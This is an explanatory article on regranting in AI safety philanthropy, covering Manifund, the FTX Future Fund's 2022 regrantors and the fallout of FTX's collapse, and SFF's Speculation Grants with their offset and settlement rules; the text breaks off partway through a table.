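# Regranting programs in AI safety philanthropy

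## What regranting is and why donors delegate budgets

Regranting is a form of philanthropy in which a donor gives chosen individuals a grant budget and lets them decide, largely alone, what to fund. Most of these individuals, called regrantors, do this part-time alongside a job in the field they fund. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Regranting in this field began in early 2022, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Future Fund started programs within weeks of each other. SFF organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. The Future Fund got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and stopped work when FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, launched a regranting program in 2023 and has run one every year since.

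Supporters of regranting think a well-placed individual can find and fund a project before any foundation has heard of it. Critics see one person spending someone else's money with very little review. Both descriptions are accurate, and the two sides disagree about which matters more.

### The path of one grant

Manifund's process is the easiest to follow because nearly all of it is public. As Manifund described it at the 2023 launch, a donor gives money to the registered US charity behind the platform and divides it among regrantors. Each regrantor can then recommend grants totaling up to their share. A grant usually begins with a conversation between a regrantor and someone with a project, though people can also post proposals on the site for regrantors to find. The regrantor chooses an amount and writes a public explanation.

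The program operator, here Manifund's staff, then checks that the grant is legal, legitimate and within the charity's mission. This check is light. Under its rules, Manifund can veto any grant for any reason, but it promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. The money then moves to the grantee's account on the site, and the grantee withdraws it. In 2023 Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks. By 2025 it was advertising less than a week from recommendation to bank account for grants that needed that speed.

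The pot never belongs to the regrantor, although people talk as if it did. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined SFF's program, Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, told his readers that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute as he saw fit. The official description is drier. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, such a budget is an entry in a spreadsheet that records how far the fund plans to listen to someone's suggestions, and the person never receives any money. (Since 2026 Manifund has also let wealthy regrantors put in their own money, which is the one real exception.)

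A regranting program can also serve as a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives a donor's money and passes it on. Many of the people regrantors want to fund are not charities, such as independent researchers, people between jobs, and teams that have not incorporated yet. Large donors in the US often give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that mostly pay out only to established charities, so they need a sponsor to fund these people. Manifund fills this role, and according to its page *Why self-fund your regranting*, its staff get the grant agreements signed and make the transfers. The same page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who concluded after paying out the first round of his own grants program that "Sending money is terrible." The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), by contrast, will not recommend money for an independent researcher who has not already found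 a sponsor.

### Who decides, who checks and who pays

Most grants in the field travel by one of three other routes.

| | Who decides | Who checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | One regrantor, within a pot | The operator's staff, mainly for legality, conflicts of interest and possible harm | The donors behind the pot |
| Staff grantmaking | A professional grantmaker who investigates the project | At least one colleague, who must sign off | The foundation's main donors |
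| Committee fund | Several fund managers, by vote or average score | The managers check one another | Donors to a common fund |
| Open call | The funder's staff, choosing among the applications that arrive | Other staff or outside reviewers | The funder that issued the call |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the standard example of staff grantmaking and by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work reports $351 million committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. SFF is roughly a tenth of that size. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* lists $34.33 million allocated in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI. SFF's main rounds use the S-Process,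 in which several evaluators state how much they value each project at each level of funding and software combines their views into grants. Its regranting program, Speculation Grants, runs alongside these rounds and makes grants faster.

The Long-Term Future Fund is a committee fund that gives grants of about $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, so its grantmaking overlaps most closely with that of regrantors. A commenter with experience on the fund explained under Manifund's launch post that its managers score each proposal and fund those with an average score above a certain level. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose numbers are often best guesses, puts the fund at about $3 million and warns that it is in transition and may pay late.

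Regranting is small next to all this. Manifund reports that its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, well under one percent of what Coefficient Giving committed. The programs also share people and money more than the table shows, so a new program does not necessarily bring in new judges. The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* payout report, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. One of its five authors, Evan Hubinger, later became a Manifund regrantor, and another, Oliver Habryka, helped design Speculation Grants.

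### Precedents

Advocates of quick funding cite Fast Grants more than any other precedent. Patrick Collison, Patrick Hsu and Tyler Cowen started it in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research while government agencies were still deciding how to respond. According to *Early stage funding markets for science* (Asparouhova, 2023), the program went from idea to launch in ten days and made its first grants within 48 hours. Four part-time staff and 20 outside reviewers handled 4,000 qualified applications that year and made 260 grants worth $50 million. The founders later surveyed the recipients. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) reports that 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. The 64% is probably too high, because the recipients were grateful and could only guess what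 would have happened otherwise. Fast Grants was a very fast open call in which a central team chose among applications, so its record supports speed and short forms but doesn't show whether budgets should go to individuals.

Angel investing is closer in structure. An angel is a wealthy individual, often a former founder, who puts small sums into very young companies on personal judgment. Venture capital firms adapted this by delegating money to scouts. Since 2009, Sequoia Capital has run a program that gives well-connected people $100,000 each of the firm's money to invest. Asparouhova counts 230 companies in its first ten years, including Uber and Stripe. Manifund argues that successful founders become angels and so help decide which startups come next, and that regranting would give AI safety researchers with good records the same kind of influence. But an angel who chooses badly loses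 money, and a scout's picks eventually have a market price. A regrantor spends a donor's money on work that will never be sold, so someone has to judge afterwards whether the grant was good, and that judgment can be as contestable as the original one.

Aaronson announced his SFF budget on January 20, 2022, a few weeks before the Future Fund began its pilot in late February. Manifund nevertheless credits the Future Fund with pioneering the model in philanthropy. The Future Fund operated on a far larger scale, which is probably why people remember it as the origin.

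### The case for delegating

The oldest argument for regranting is that regrantors know things large funders don't. "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities," the Future Fund wrote when it announced its program. A researcher knows which colleague is about to quit for lack of salary and which impressive applicant is hard to work with, and little of this appears in application forms. Four months into the program, the Future Fund's staff judged that they would not otherwise have known about most of the grants their regrantors had brought them, and that these were about as good as the rest of their grants. This was an early assessment of their own program, but the staff were in a good position to know which grants were new to them.

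A related argument is that committees can pass over unusual projects that one reviewer strongly favors. Suppose three reviewers score proposals out of ten and the fund picks the highest average. A project that gets a 9 and two 4s loses to one that gets three 6s. Asparouhova found that many funders of early-stage science deliberately avoid choosing this way and look for a champion, a reviewer who strongly favors a project and will stake their reputation on it. Regranting gives that role to the regrantor. This makes sense if most of the good comes from a few outliers and a failed grant loses only the money spent.

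Donors also delegate budgets because professional grantmakers are scarce. The people who understand the field well enough can usually do the research themselves. Manifund argues that foundations run into limits on hiring, management and trust as they grow, whereas giving a budget to one more expert is easy and the expert keeps their job. Manifund was raising money when it wrote this, but Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also names staff time as the main limit on scaling its impact. Coefficient Giving has also been removing some of the delay that made regranting attractive. A typical grant there now needs sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and it approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

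The Future Fund reported that regrants took less than half as much staff time per dollar as its open call. Part of that saving comes from not counting the regrantors' time. The Future Fund paid its regrantors, but Manifund, at least at its launch, did not.

The last argument is that donors can delay a project by waiting for each other to fund it. When two funders like the same project and either could pay for it, each would rather the other did, so that its own money can go to something else. Both therefore wait, and the project starts late or not at all. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has described its efforts to avoid "waiting out" the other donors who use its research. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* describes a cruder version, in which foundations refuse to commit first and demand a track record that nobody can build without funding. *Solving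 donation coordination problems* argues that if the other donor would use the money about as well as you would, holding back gains little, and it can be better to give as soon as the chance arises.

A regrantor is well placed to fund a project first, since the sums are small and no committee has to agree. The public write-up then gives larger funders information they can use to decide whether to contribute. Manifund cites a survey of AI safety research that began with an $8,000 regrant from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind; a post mentioning it led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest. But Manifund also tells regrantors that its donors do not want to pay for things Open Philanthropy would have covered, and a regrantor who takes that too seriously will wait for other funders too. Manifund seems aware of this risk and warns regrantors not to overthink it.

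### The case against

Delegating budgets can also allow favoritism, because grants get little review and the person who knows a project best is often a friend or colleague of whoever runs it. Manifund even allows regrantors to fund their own projects, with extra scrutiny. Favoritism can also affect who is chosen as a regrantor. A commenter on Manifund's launch post objected that a founder's partner had received a $50,000 budget despite having no record as a grantmaker. The founder replied that the two of them, by then married, held budgets to test their own product, and invited readers to judge the grants. Asparouhova doubts that scouts are more prone to self-dealing than other grantmakers, since their standing among their peers is at stake, but this is reassuring only where those peers can see the grants.

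The objection that regrantors will make mistakes is harder to answer. Several committee members have to misjudge a harmful project before it gets funded, but a single regrantor can fund one alone, so each additional regrantor increases the risk. The Future Fund itself said it was reasonable to worry about spending too quickly and without adequate oversight.

### How far delegation pays: an invented example

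Manifund summarizes its case for regranting in one sentence: "Many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." The argument depends mostly on comparing a new grantmaker's first grants with a professional's last ones, which some made-up numbers can illustrate.

Suppose a central funder gives away many millions of dollars a year. Its last $1 million goes to the weakest grants it still thinks are worth making, and yields 1 unit of good per dollar. Ten regrantors each know of a project or two that the funder has never heard of, so the first $100,000 each of them grants yields 1.5 units per dollar. The second $100,000 each of them grants goes to projects they know less well, and yields only 0.8 units per dollar.

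Moving $1 million from the center to the ten regrantors produces 1.5 million units, 500,000 more than the center would have produced. If the funder then doubles every pot, the second million produces 800,000 units, 200,000 fewer than the center would have produced at 1 unit per dollar. The funder could easily miss this loss, because the pots still average 1.15 units per dollar, which looks better than the center's marginal grants. Giving the second million to ten new regrantors would be better, provided ten more people with the same kind of knowledge exist. A program that tops up the pots of its most active regrantors assumes that their returns fall more slowly than in this example.

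Overlap also reduces the gain. If the center would have funded half of those first grants anyway, the regrantors have only freed $500,000 of central money for projects worth 1 unit per dollar, and the gain from the first million drops to 250,000 units. With complete overlap, the donor gives up a layer of review and gains nothing. The case for delegation therefore depends on having many small budgets and choosing regrantors who can find projects that the center would miss.

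## The FTX Future Fund's regrantors, 2022

The Future Fund set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors, about fifty times what Manifund's regrantors gave away in 2025. The program lasted less than nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supplied most of the money. When the fund opened in late February 2022, its four team members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Nick Beckstead, who had worked on grants at Open Philanthropy. According to Fortune (2022), they planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year, or $25 million per team member, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

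AI was one of ten areas the fund supported because it expected them to matter for humanity's long-term future. Regrantors could also pay for work on pandemics, forecasting, economic growth or the governance of space. Another area was effective altruism, a movement MacAskill co-founded to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

### Pots, screening and pay

In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (2022) wrote that the team designed the core of the program in early January and spent much of the next three months adjusting it to reduce the risk of harm. A pilot with about 20 people began in late February, and the fund expanded it to more than 100 regrantors in early April.

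The regrantors' budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the bottom of that range. The budgets expired after six months, though the fund refilled them for regrantors whose grants it liked. In its call for regrantors, the FTX Future Fund described the job as extremely independent: regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, handle all contact with grantees and answer for the quality of their work, while the fund would do little more than get the money to the grantee. It wanted people with "great grant ideas that we're likely to miss" and leaned toward those who did not already have easy access to funding. It also told regrantors it would be less willing to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders already supported. Some readers objected that the fund did not publish the regrantors' names.

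More than 60 other people joined as grant recommenders. They had no budget but could send in suggestions through a short form, and the staff gave these some weight. A regrantor's recommendation counted for much more. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) said the staff would "presumptively approve" it after screening it for risks.

An ordinary Future Fund grant needed a recommendation, a check for red flags, an endorsement from a second staff member and an independent final sign-off, with technical experts joining where relevant. For regrants, the staff focused on the risks of legal trouble, bad publicity, conflicts of interest, interference with other funders and harm to the effective altruism community. They discussed doubtful cases in dedicated Slack channels. They could also suggest improvements, which the regrantor was free to ignore. Regrantors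 usually had an answer within 72 hours. Beckstead described these steps in May 2022 because some people believed the fund was approving almost anything.

The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund later put its own money into projects they had seeded. This rewarded regrantors for spotting small projects that could grow, but also for backing projects the staff were likely to want anyway. The second incentive worked against the fund's hope that regrantors would find opportunities its staff had missed.

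Chance played some part in who joined which program. Beckstead says the team added randomness to make selection fairer and to lower its "expressive stakes", meaning that people would have less reason to take not receiving a budget as a judgment on them. This was a sensible precaution in a small professional community where friends were likely to compare budgets. The fund later reported less drama over selection than it had expected.

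### What the regrantors funded

By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Some were made through the regrantors, some came from a three-week open call, and the rest went to projects that the fund's own staff had found. The mean sizes in the table are calculated from the Future Fund's rounded totals.

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
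| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total value | $31 million | $26 million | $73 million |
| Mean size | $185,000 | $377,000 | $2.9 million |
| Grants under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| Grants of $500,000 or more | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| AI grants | 60 | 15 | 1 |
| Money for AI | $11 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Hardly any regrants were close to the mean of $185,000. About two thirds of the regrants, 110 in all, were for less than $50,000. They totaled $2 million, or roughly $18,000 each. Another 11 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $23 million, about three quarters of all the money, and averaged $2.1 million. The remaining 47 grants totaled $7 million.

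The fund's largest listed regrant was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. This was more than twice the total value of the 110 small grants. It was also larger than most regrantors' budgets, so either one regrantor had an unusually large budget or several combined theirs.

The program made many small grants, but they used very little of its money. The case for regranting is strongest for an expert's first $100,000, spent on people the expert already knows, and the 110 small grants fit that description well. Three quarters of the Future Fund's regranting money went to large grants, where delegation has the least obvious advantage. A foundation can justify investigating a $2 million grant properly, so the argument that its staff have no time to look is much weaker.

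Regrantors made most of the fund's small grants. Of its 119 grants under $50,000, 110 came from regrantors and only six from the open call, which received more than 1,700 applications. Either people seldom applied to the open call for so little or the staff seldom chose those who did. In practice, someone who needed $15,000 for a summer of research usually had to get it from a regrantor.

AI safety depended on regrantors more than most of the fund's other areas did. Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and directed more than half of its AI money, while the staff made one AI grant. If the fund counted the regrant to Ought under AI, as its description suggests, the other 59 regrants averaged about $100,000.

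One of those was up to $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, which planned to teach up to 100 students machine learning and AI safety for nine weeks over a summer. AI Impacts, a research group, got up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. A $50,000 regrant paid for prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to detect whether a neural network will suddenly change its behavior under a hidden condition. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. *FTX grants*, a data file of the fund's grants, also lists $95,000 in July to create Apart Research, an organization meant to help people share AI safety ideas and enter the field.

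Some regrants funded work further from what AI safety funders usually support. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting received $2 million to hire a director and a team of forecasters. Another $150,000 went toward a memoir by Moncef Slaoui that would cover his time running Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

The fund's favorite example of a fast grant came from biosecurity. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and wrote to offer him funding to work on the subject full time. Leach had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and he took a position at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security instead. The fund credits the regrantor for Leach's decision. This claim is more believable than most of its kind, because Leach had a concrete alternative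 with a deadline and the regrantor approached him. An open call could have been as fast, but Leach would have had to think of applying.

Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events, dealt with two of the fund's channels in the same month. One of its founders, who writes as akrolsmir, recalls that Linchuan Zhang had reviewed an earlier application from Manifold to the Long-Term Future Fund. In March 2022 Zhang turned out to be a Future Fund regrantor and offered to lead the company's first investment round, with $250,000 at once and another $750,000 if Manifold could raise the same amount elsewhere. The founders had to learn to pitch to other investors to meet that condition, which akrolsmir came to think was wise. The condition also shows that a regrantor could be careful with a large sum. Because Zhang already knew the company from work for another funder, the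 Future Fund could use an assessment it had not had to make.

Manifold also applied to the open call that month, for money to run prediction markets that pay out to charity. The fund took eight weeks to decide and then granted $500,000. Manifold set up a charity to receive the grant, and that charity became Manifund, the organization that has done the most to continue regranting since 2022.

### How the fund judged its regrantors

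In its June update, the Future Fund called regranting the model it was most excited about. It had listed seven hopes and fears for regranting and rated each against its expectations. Regranting did better than expected at finding projects the staff had not known about, avoiding waste, avoiding harmful grants, and avoiding quarrels over who got a budget. The fund saw promising signs on launching new projects and bringing in new people but thought it was too early to tell. Staff time came out about as well as the team had hoped.

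The fund said that most regrants were new to it, and that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of regrants by value without deferring to the regrantor. The first claim is about the number of grants, two thirds of which were small, while the 80% is a share of dollars, three quarters of which went to 11 grants. Even if the staff had disliked all 110 small grants, the share they approved of would have dropped by only six or seven percentage points. The 80% therefore mainly reflects their view of a few large grants, and is little evidence of what they thought of the student stipends and career changes that made up most of the grants.

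A regrantor can help by finding a project that the staff have missed, or by seeing merit in one that they would have turned down. If the staff would have approved 80% of the money on their own judgment, most of the benefit came from finding projects, and only about $6 million went to projects that were funded because the staff deferred to a regrantor. This isn't surprising, since the fund had looked for people who shared its values and paid them partly according to whether it later agreed with them. The 80% is less encouraging for donors who want independent judgment from regrantors than it was for the fund, because perfect agreement would mean that regrantors were only finding projects the staff would have approved anyway.

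The fund was less happy with its open call. Its staff funded 4% of the applications, and the call took about twice as long as they had hoped. Each application had two readers, and most of the funded ones also went to two or more outside experts. First readers gave about 340 applications at least 6 out of 10, but the fund turned down roughly 280 of these, and the staff spent much of their time arguing over borderline cases. With a regrant, someone had already debated the case, or had at least taken a position on it.

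Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and the difference per grant was larger still. Suppose the open call took 1,000 hours of staff time for its $26 million. At less than half that rate, the regrantors' $31 million would have taken under 600 hours. That is about three and a half hours for each of their 168 grants, against more than 14 for each of the open call's 69. The 1,000 hours are made up, so only the ratio is meaningful. The open-call hours include rejecting more than 1,600 applicants. Neither figure counts the applicants' own time. Most open-call applicants write a proposal and get no funding, and a commenter on the update pointed out that an open call probably takes more of applicants' time than regranting does.

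The staff also had different hopes for the open call. They wanted founders from outside their circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, to propose new projects, but few did. Most of the applications they liked came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. Commenters thought the test was unfair because three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to hear about a fund, come up with a project and write a proposal. One of them had connections to effective altruism and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, but first heard of the Future Fund in mid-April, after the deadline.

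The fund did not plan another open call for the next few months, and it had dropped its public form for suggesting grants because the suggestions were less useful than it had hoped. That left regrantors and staff as the main routes to funding, and both worked through people they knew or came across. Regranting seemed to take less work than the open call, partly because nobody had to reply to the people it never reached.

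The staff's own grants were the least experimental part of the fund. They put $15 million into Longview Philanthropy, which would choose its own grants; about $14 million into the Centre for Effective Altruism; and $10 million into HelixNano, a company working on a vaccine against all variants of COVID-19. The team had expected the best of these opportunities to find funding elsewhere anyway, and still thought so in June. This suggested that regranting had more counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. The fund hadn't measured that impact and relied on the staff's sense of which opportunities they would have heard about without regrantors.

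The team that designed the program made all of these judgments about ten weeks after its full launch, when hardly any regrants had produced results. So the staff were comparing proposals when they said the regrants were about as good as their other grants, and they knew who had recommended each one. But they acknowledged that some grants might look poor in retrospect, and that their screening might have blocked good projects along with bad ones. They also reported that more than half of the regrantors had not made any grants.

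The pace of spending suggests that regrantors did not make grants just to use up their expiring budgets. They had used about $31 million of more than $100 million by mid-June. Fortune reports that the fund as a whole had awarded $160 million by September 1, about $28 million more than in June. Even if regrantors had made all of the summer's grants, they would have spent only about $59 million with a month of the trial left.

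### The collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's team announced its resignation the same day (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023, summarizing a Reuters report). The team said it could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the honesty of the business behind the fund. It expected many of its commitments to go unpaid. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

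A person familiar with the matter put the unpaid promises at about $90 million, according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. That would be more than half of the $160 million the fund had awarded by September, although the $90 million may include promises from the autumn. Two recipients, MITRE, a research nonprofit that does much of its work for the US government, and Our World in Data, to which the fund had pledged $7.5 million, had backed out months earlier. Both did so because of red flags they found but would not describe.

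Grantees who had already received their money could be asked to return it. A bankrupt company's estate collects its assets to pay its creditors. Under US law, the estate can also demand the return of gifts the company made while it was insolvent, since the creditors got nothing in exchange for them. Lawyers call this a clawback, and it can apply even to recipients who knew nothing of any wrongdoing. Someone who had received half of a grant could lose the second half and also face a demand to return the first.

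A few organizations returned the money on principle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of the law. It set the full amount aside and by 2024 had paid it to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative costs. ARC called its case straightforward because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters ready to replace the funding. It thought the question was harder for groups that had spent the money on things they would never have done without FTX.

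Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects in the movement, paid back much more. Its *EV updates* gives the settlement as $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *habryka's Quick takes* quotes a statement from the British charity regulator that puts the British charity's share at about $4.2 million, so the American one paid about $22.5 million. A law firm that Effective Ventures hired found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud. The group then decided to turn its projects into independent organizations, partly because the affair had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many of them inside one legal structure.

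In 2023, FTX's new managers were also exploring whether they could get back the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, had received in 2022, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers*.

In 2024 a court-appointed examiner reported on the FTX bankruptcy, and Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the passage on charities. FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. For the smallest donations, they decided that recovery would probably cost more than it brought in. However, Open Philanthropy's lawyers knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

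A few recipients did end up in court. The PacerMonitor docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that in May 2024 the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that later played a role in regranting.

For most of the others, the threat ended that November, when the US deadline for such suits passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that a demand letter did not extend the deadline. Only recipients whom the estate had already sued, or who had signed an agreement to pause the deadline, remained at risk. One grantee from New Zealand replied that the limit there is six years, but doubted that FTX's American lawyers would hire a New Zealand firm to recover a small grant. Another grantee, no longer at risk, gave the entire grant to GiveWell's top charities and GiveDirectly.

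Emergency help came mostly from Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its own areas, including AI risk and biosecurity. Grantees could apply if they had never received their money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy had just paused most new commitments in the part of its budget that covered these areas, but it said it would still consider urgent requests and would weigh those from FTX grantees against its other opportunities. Donors who could give $100,000 or more could either contribute to the effort or, with the applicants' permission, have Open Philanthropy forward suitable applications to them.

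Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees through a change of career plans. That is less than 1% of the $90 million in unpaid promises, but it excludes relief grants to organizations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately.

### What FTX broke and what regranting broke

The unpaid grants and the clawbacks would have happened even if the fund had had no regrantors. By June, about $101 million of the fund's $132 million had gone through the open call and the staff, and those grantees lost their funder on the same day as the regrantors' grantees. Effective Ventures, which paid the largest settlement described above, included the Centre for Effective Altruism, to which the fund's staff had awarded $14 million.

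Regranting did affect who was exposed to FTX's collapse, because it was the channel for small grants to individuals, who are badly placed to survive the sudden loss of a funder. ARC had savings and other donors, but a student who had spent a $15,000 stipend on rent had neither, and had no lawyer to read a clawback letter. Losing a grant also does the most harm to people who changed their plans because of it. The regrantors had looked for people like Leach, who turn down another job because someone they have just met promises them a salary.

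The hundred regrantors also brought their own views on which projects to support, but all the money still came from one man's businesses, so delegation did not spread the risk from the donor. Nobody had asked the regrantors to examine FTX's accounts or could reasonably have expected them to. MITRE and Our World in Data did find something wrong, but they were established institutions with the resources to check where their money came from, which most regrant recipients lacked.

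Some outsiders had worried about depending so heavily on FTX. In May 2022, Peter Wildeford commented on Beckstead's post, asking whether it had been a mistake to put FTX so prominently in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could hurt effective altruism. Beckstead and Bankman-Fried both answered other comments on the post, but nobody answered Wildeford's. After FTX collapsed, Wildeford wrote that the lack of an answer was sad.

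Donors can partly protect a regranting program from their own collapse by handing over the cash before regrantors start recommending grants, as Manifund's donors do. The program then can't lose money it was only promised, though a bankruptcy estate may still try to claw back gifts it has received. Having several donors reduces both risks.

None of this shows whether regranting worked. The fund had planned to end the trial around the start of October and then systematically review the process and the quality of the grants. No such review seems to have been published. FTX failed about six weeks after the trial was due to end, and the people who would have written the review resigned.

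The Future Fund had, almost by accident, the makings of a proper experiment, because it had partly randomized who took part in which program. A commenter on the June update compared this to courts that assign cases to judges at random, which economists use to study whether some kinds of judge reach better decisions. The fund could have compared regrantors with recommenders to learn whether holding a budget led to better grants than only being able to suggest them. The same commenter proposed comparing open-call projects that had just made the cut with those that had just missed it, since the two groups should have been nearly alike at the start. Either comparison would have required judging the projects a few years later, including the ones that got nothing. Whoever holds the fund's records could still make these comparisons.

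## Speculation Grants: budgets that grow when later judges agree

Unlike the Future Fund, SFF built a review of regrants into its program from the start. People called Speculators make grants between SFF's main rounds, and evaluators in the next main round assign each grant a value. SFF then adjusts each Speculator's budget accordingly. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, designed the system with Oliver Habryka, and Jaan Tallinn funds it.

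The program began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and roughly $4 million. By February 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had about 40 Speculators with a total of about $20 million. SFF distributed about the same amount in its entire 2024 main round ($19.86 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). A Speculator's budget is typically $400,000, and the average is about $500,000. Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses the Speculators, who can stay anonymous. The 18 who have let SFF publish their names include Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the philosopher Seth Lazar.

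### The offset rule

A Speculator can approve a grant without anyone else's agreement, though SFF expects them to tell the other Speculators. Applicants fill in the full application for the next main round, and SFF warns them, "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." A grant could in principle come a week after the request, but Speculators have no deadline, and some wait until the main round has closed to see who else has applied. Once a Speculator approves a grant, most organizations receive the money within a month, whereas a main round takes six to eight months.

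SFF treats an early grant as an advance on whatever the project gets in the main round. Once the main round recommends a total for the project, SFF recommends only the amount, if any, by which that total exceeds the early grant. Suppose a project received $50,000 early. If the evaluators later recommend a total of $30,000, the project gets no more money but keeps its $50,000, which is $20,000 more than they thought it should have. If they recommend $120,000, it gets another $70,000 and ends up with the same amount it would have received without the early grant.

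A project's total is the larger of its Speculation Grant and the amount the evaluators later recommend, so an applicant can't lose money by accepting the early grant. SFF warns, however, that a poor evaluation afterwards can hurt the reputation of both the project and the Speculator. The early grant costs Tallinn extra only when it exceeds the evaluators' recommendation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists early grants beside final recommendations, so outsiders can check how often the early grants were larger. Of its 88 entries, 82 had early grants, worth $7.67 million altogether. Seven of those 82 received more early than the evaluators later recommended, by a total of $590,000, or about 8% of the early money. The Secure AI Project received $520,000 early and a final recommendation of $383,000, and the Mathematical Metaphysics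 Institute received $235,000 and a recommendation of $85,000. More often, the early grant was a small part of a much larger recommendation. PIBBSS, a research organization that approaches AI safety through the study of natural and social systems, received $20,000 early and a final recommendation of $1,014,000.

The 8% is too flattering, because the announcement covers only projects that the evaluators chose to fund. Ethan, who runs the company that operates SFF, said in a reply to the critical 2026 post *SFF is very suboptimal* that about 120 proposals competed that year. So about 30 got no recommendation, and most of those had probably received early grants too.

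The gap was much wider in the second half of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) listed 12 recipients of early grants totaling $3.7 million, and nearly half of that money exceeded what evaluators later recommended. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, received $885,000 early, but evaluators in SFF's main round recommended only $48,000. They recommended nothing for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford that had received $275,000 early. The evaluators took into account that another program, Lightspeed Grants, had already recommended money for both projects, so the low amounts don't necessarily mean they thought poorly of either one.

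### How SFF settles an impact future

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its record of an early grant an impact future, by analogy with a financial future. Its value depends on the evaluators' later opinion, as a financial future's value depends on a later price. SFF illustrates the procedure with an imaginary Speculator called Alice, who has a pot of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. Her pot immediately drops to $150,000. After the next main round, SFF settles the future in four steps.

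1. Using the evaluators' combined numbers, SFF counts the most valuable dollar in the round as worth $1 and measures all the others against it. On that scale, Alice's $50,000 is worth $33,000. This is the grant's first-dollar value, and it can't exceed the size of the grant.
2. Tallinn chooses a settlement budget, the total that SFF will put back into the Speculators' pots. If it is larger than the sum of the grants under evaluation, the program grows. If it is smaller, the program shrinks.
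3. SFF divides the settlement budget by the sum of all the first-dollar values. The result is the normalizer, which is 3 in this example.
4. SFF multiplies the grant's first-dollar value by the normalizer and adds the result to Alice's pot. She gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, so her new pot is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

The normalizer depends on everyone's grants. Suppose a second Speculator, Bob, who is not in SFF's example, also starts with $200,000 and gives $100,000 to a project that the evaluators value at only $17,000. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at $150,000, the total Alice and Bob have spent. The first-dollar values add up to $50,000, so the normalizer is again 3.

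| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pot | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Early grant | $50,000 | $100,000 |
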